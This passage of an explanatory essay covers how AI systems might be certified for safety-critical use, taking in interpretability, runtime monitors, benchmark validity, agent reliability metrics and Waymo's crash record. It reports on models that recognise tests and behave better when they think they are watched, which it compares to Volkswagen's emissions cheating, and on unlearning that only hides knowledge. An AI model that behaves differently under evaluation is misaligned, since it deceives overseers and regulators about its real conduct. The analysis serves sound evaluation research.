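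Their main example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the limit among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose noise is always present and glare affects 1% of driving. If each gets half of the limit, the brake's failure rate during glare can be 100 times its failure rate from noise. Dividing the limit this way gives engineers a specific failure rate to test for each condition.

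The example outlines the procedure but gives no measured failure rate from a real car. Its limit is also per hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a limit of one in a billion per image could be far too lenient, although the car might still brake after misreading one image.

A more basic problem is that gRoMA uses only images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians in clear photographs, those misses don't affect the score. Adding noise to photographs of people walking also doesn't produce images of a person crawling or carrying a mattress. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover conditions unlike the tested ones, and that random sampling could miss a small but catastrophic weakness. The certificate measures how stable the network's correct answers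 are, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how often a car will fail to brake.

### Reading the network

Interpretability researchers try to reduce the opacity by working out what the parts of a network do. For several years, many doubted they could do this neuron by neuron. For example, a neuron in one vision network fired for both cats and cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers instead trained additional neural networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate a network's activity into clearer concepts. A regulator who relied on sparse autoencoders would have to trust that they represent the original network accurately.

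Several results in 2026 revived interest in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that most neurons make sense on their own. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates from early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

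Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees that as one job that grew, but another researcher might count two.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined both what makes a model's neurons fire and what they add to its output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its output is consistent. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also found that a fact usually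 depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

These findings make networks look less tangled than they did in 2023. But a description of a neuron still has to predict what the neuron does. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that a judge model given such a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, researchers switched neurons off and replaced their strong activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This recovered 73% of the recoverable performance loss. A reviewer of flight software would not accept descriptions of each line of code that were this unreliable.

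The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. For each token (a word or part of a word), the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons and the largest needs about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, which is Cammarata's rough figure for a different model, a reviewer would face more than 8,000 unexplained neurons per token. Even if the reviewer knew what every neuron does, they would still have to work out what the neurons do in combination.

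A regulator would care most about unusual inputs, where ordinary tests are weakest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the explanations hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. This is a fair test of their value for qualification, since an explanation that works only on familiar text adds little to what ordinary tests already show.

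Interpretability may be useful sooner for finding faults than for proving that none exist. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviors in modified models. They also found that most of the methods they studied for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. Such a model could pass an ordinary test of its answers, but internal evidence that the knowledge remains would give a regulator good reason to reject it. Finding no fault would be much weaker evidence for approving a model, unless auditors had measured how often they find planted faults.

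A complete explanation of a model's internals is no longer the top priority of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to check from outside.

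### Putting a simple monitor around the AI

Engineers can also leave the network opaque and limit what it can do. Suppose a network adjusts an airliner's stabilizer to save fuel. A few lines of ordinary code could cap each movement at 0.6 degrees and disconnect the network if the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree. A regulator could then require the strictest evidence for that code, including full requirements traceability, and accept weaker evidence for the network. Boeing's repaired MCAS has similar limits, though they apply to conventional software.

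If the network requests a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such request in a million, a dangerous movement gets through about once in a billion hours. Testers could gather evidence for both figures in a reasonable time. But multiplying them is valid only if the monitor's failure rate holds for the dangerous requests the network actually makes. If both rely on the same faulty sensor vane, the fault may cause the network to request a dangerous movement and the monitor to miss it.

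The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A reactor can shut down, and Levy and Perl suggest that a car could switch to a "minimum risk maneuver", such as pulling over. An aircraft a few seconds from landing has fewer options. Handing control to the pilots may be the best one, but the MAX crashes showed that a manufacturer can badly misjudge how pilots will respond to a sudden problem.

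Monitors work well where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a network might search thousands of routes around a storm, and a short program could check that the chosen route clears the mountains and leaves enough fuel. Levy and Perl also want a monitor to detect when conditions move outside the certified domain. This is easy if the domain is a range of speeds, but recognizing unfamiliar weather in a camera image may require another neural network, which would have the same problems as the first.

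For an emergency brake, a monitor could use radar to block braking when the road is clear. To catch a pedestrian the network missed, the monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself, and engineers used a network because they couldn't write ordinary code for that. Radar would detect some of the pedestrians the network missed, but it misses some too. For the medical summarizer, a simple program could check that every allergy in the hospital's database appears in the summary, but not that the summary describes the patient's illness correctly.

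Nobody can write a simple monitor for an assistant that advises pilots in an unfamiliar emergency, because no short list of rules separates good advice from bad. An airline could still test the assistant in simulators, much as drug companies test drugs on patients. But 3,000 good answers in a row would support only the claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is bad, and only for emergencies like the simulated ones.

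## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

An airline could put its emergency assistant through 3,000 simulated emergencies and still be unsure how it would handle a real one. How far test results carry over to use depends on the test's validity, which Song and colleagues define as how well an assessment tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". Testing a pressure transmitter in a steam chamber is useful only if the results predict what the transmitter will do in a reactor.

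### Three kinds of validity in one science quiz

GPQA is an AI benchmark with 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 87%, and B's developer announces that B is capable of "graduate-level reasoning".

Internal validity concerns whether B scored higher because it is the better model. Other possible explanations are that its training data included some of the questions, or that the testers gave it a better prompt. Chance is less likely, because the margin of error on the difference is just under 5 points at 95% confidence.

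A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows 83% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 87%. A chemist who asks the model about a new problem has no list of answers to give it. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order. The old scores ranked the models well but underestimated how often they would be wrong on new photographs. Koyejo compares a score that only ranks models to a compass. A regulator needs a certificate, which has to predict how the system will behave in actual use.

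A test has construct validity if its score measures the quality that the announcement claims for the model. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, argues that GPQA's questions don't test reasoning. That seems too strong, since many of them take several steps to solve. But testers who mark only the multiple-choice answer can't tell whether the model reasoned its way to it or remembered it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* also blames how people interpret and market the results.

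GPQA is not unusual among AI benchmarks. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few evaluate AI capabilities rigorously.

### Steam has a worst case

The steam test predicts use well because it reproduces the worst accident the transmitter must survive, so engineers can infer that the transmitter will survive anything milder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from car safety. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, and engineers have a physical theory that explains why.

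Nobody can order a language model's inputs from mild to severe in this way. Models that excel in programming contests can still fail a question like "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?", which comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks. Passing a hard test therefore does not guarantee passing an easier one. The inputs also have no agreed boundary, because a user can type anything.

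The problem is worse for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a conventional failure rate requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. The transmitter has all three, but for an agent even the definition of failure is ambiguous. If an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, one tester could count that as a success and another as a dangerous failure.

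### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked for features of reliability that recur across aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control, and settled on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

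The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, reading files and combining the information. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
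| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Five runs of every task | Outcomes varied even for the newest models. Agents chose similar actions but changed their order. |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Faults with a probability of 20%, altered data formats, five paraphrases | Most models coped well with faults and new formats. Sensitivity to wording varied widely. |
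| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines them | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Calibration improved. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | Another language model judged the transcripts | The newest models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

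An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A hospital that wanted doctors to review only the riskiest summaries would depend on discrimination, which has improved less than calibration.

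For consistency of outcomes, the researchers estimate the success rate p on each task and average this score over all the tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A success rate of 0.5 scores 0, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A rate of 0.8 scores 0.36, and a rate of 0.1 scores 0.64, so an agent that fails nine times out of ten scores higher than one that succeeds four times out of five. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to separate reliability from ability. A company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but occasional failures could happen anywhere.

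Five runs also make erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5 can't succeed exactly half the time in five runs, so its average measured score is 0.2 instead of 0.

### Two years of newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

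This finding supports testing reliability separately from accuracy, but newer agents may still be much more useful. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 0.1 to 0.8, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0.36, although most users would consider the change a large improvement. The overall score is also an unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness metrics had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum.

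The overall score is also not the probability that the agent will complete a task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark, where it completed 62.8% of the tasks, and 0.89 on the other, where it completed 79.5%. An aviation engineer who read 0.79 as the chance of success on the first benchmark would overestimate it by about 16 percentage points.

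Safety is left out of the average score because an average can hide a rare disaster. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 for safety on one benchmark. If five runs of all 165 GAIA tasks, or 825 runs, produce no violations, the 3/n rule excludes only violation rates above one in 275. Even that limit is optimistic, because the runs repeat the same tasks and so are not independent.

The researchers also note that they used one software setup per benchmark, and that a different setup could change the results. They add that setting the temperature to zero where they could may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at a temperature chosen for accuracy.

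Two benchmarks from November 2026 suggest that inconsistency persists. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, in families of four related prompts, and repeated each one. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across the repeats and variants. The questions were harder than most easy questions, because at least one of five models had to get each original question wrong during development. The 85.8% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday questions, but the drop from 96% or more shows how far single-attempt accuracy can overstate consistency.

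*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test that gives agents short requests and a realistic clutter of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, agents running on leading models failed to fully complete about 40 of its 100 tasks. A messy test should resemble office work more closely than a tidy one, but that alone doesn't show that its scores predict performance in an office.

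### Rewording a request

Stanovsky and colleagues examined whether small changes in wording affect a safety score. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that counts a refusal as the safe response. They wrote each request in 20 formats with the same meaning, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation, and gave every version to 11 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model judged the 35,200 responses.

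For most models, the safety score was at least 5 percentage points higher in the best format than in the worst. For one model, Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points. These figures are differences between a model's overall scores, not the share of requests on which its response changed, and most of the models were small. Levy and Perl therefore misdescribe the result when they cite it as showing that "leading" models shift between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

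The share of decisions that change between formats could be larger than the difference in scores. Suppose a model refuses 140 of 160 requests in one format and 148 in another, a difference of 5 percentage points. At least eight decisions must have changed, but as many as 32 could have, if the requests it failed to refuse were entirely different in each format.

A model's decision can also change when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. That share depends partly on which model judges the answers, and it fell to 27.3% with a different language model as the judge.

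Both experiments show that a single run in a single format is weak evidence about a model's safety. Stanovsky and colleagues go further, arguing that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. They would require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for other uses. But sensitivity to wording is also a reason for better sampling. If a hospital's doctors phrase their requests in many ways, testers can collect a random sample of those phrasings and estimate the average failure rate across them. For a general-purpose model, someone must first decide whose phrasings to collect.

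### Training to the test

A manufacturer can read the steam test's requirements and design a transmitter to pass. That does no harm, because a transmitter that passes has withstood the steam. But an AI developer who trains a model on cases like those in a test may get a model that passes without behaving better anywhere else.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas and measured how often it misbehaved. Training directly on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting misbehavior on the same test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

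A score can improve because the system's behavior really changed or because the system practiced for the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A regulator who relied on a published test would face this problem constantly because, as Koyejo points out, companies will optimize against whatever standard a regulator writes into a rule. A separate audit that developers can't train for is a good safeguard, but it is also a test, and someone still has to check whether it predicts behavior in use.

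### Recognizing a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. It checked signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these signs matched a laboratory test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road, it released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

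Language models can often recognize tests too. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers have also seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

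Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, so an investigator could look for the code and the people responsible. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody could find the behavior by reading its parameters. Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning may also miss many cases, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

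The closest thing AI has to a road test is replaying real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations representative of recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label any disallowed content. The model should be less likely to recognize this as a test because real users wrote the messages. The mix of requests is also realistic, though OpenAI warns that it drifts over time. A replay can't show how users would have responded to the new model, and it covers only requests in the sample, so it can miss rare ones.

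### Waymo's 270 million miles

The best evidence of how an AI system performs in service comes from Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

Chance can't explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 270 million miles. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over that distance, and an 82% reduction would leave 194. Random variation in that count is about plus or minus 28, so the reduction would lie between roughly 79% and 85%.

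The comparison with human drivers is less certain, and Waymo analyzed its own record. In earlier analyses, Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police reports and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas, with an adjustment for unreported injury crashes. Errors in those estimates could change the result. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller in a comparison with sober, attentive people in new cars.

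None of this is likely to erase Waymo's advantage, because that would require the human crash rate used for comparison to be more than five times the true rate. If it were 50% too high, Waymo's cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rarer. Even if no fatal crash had occurred in the 270 million miles, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. The miles also cover many versions of the software, so an average over them may not describe the current version.

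Another limit became clear in November 2026, when several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its city service continued. By November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

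Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't change its injury-crash rate. A fleet can have a low average injury-crash rate across all roads and still have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation, which every car running the same software may share. For qualification, the record supports a claim about injury crashes in the kinds of driving that make up most of the miles, but it gives little support for extending the operating domain to freeway construction zones.

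It also shows how safe the cars were in service, but not that any earlier test predicted their safety. Even after a poor test, the cars could have a good record because they happened to be safe.

### What would show that a test predicts use

The most direct evidence would come from comparing predictions with later results. Suppose 20 hospitals each test a medical summarizer. Before using it, each hospital writes down a range that it is 95% confident will contain the rate of unacceptable summaries in a later check. Clinicians then mark a random sample of real summaries by the same rules as in the test. If the tests predict behaviour in use, about 19 of the 20 results should fall within their ranges. If only 12 do, the tests have missed an important source of error.

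Nineteen out of 20 would be good evidence but not conclusive. If each range had only an 80% chance of being right, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least 19 being right. The hospitals would also have to use several models, because predictions for the same model might all be right or wrong together. And the ranges would have to be narrow enough to inform a decision, since a range of 0% to 100% is always right.

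Developers and operators could do something similar now. OpenAI could publish the rates it estimates from replayed conversations next to the rates it observes after release. Waymo could state an expected crash rate before it enters each new city and compare it with the actual rate a year later. Matches across many releases or cities would be much stronger evidence than a single match.

The kinds of failure found in testing and in use should match, as well as the rates. If a hospital's test found mostly omitted allergies, but doctors later find mostly invented diagnoses, the two rates might agree by coincidence. To check whether the model recognises tests, researchers could also mix test cases into real traffic, with the same format and tools, and see whether it behaves differently on them.

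This kind of check works best for failures common enough to count. Supporting a limit of one dangerous summary in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 summaries without a dangerous one. Twenty hospitals could check 1,500 each, but the combined result would support the limit only for their average rate. One hospital with unusual patients could have a much higher rate, and checking its 1,500 summaries would probably not reveal this unless the rate was above about one in 500.
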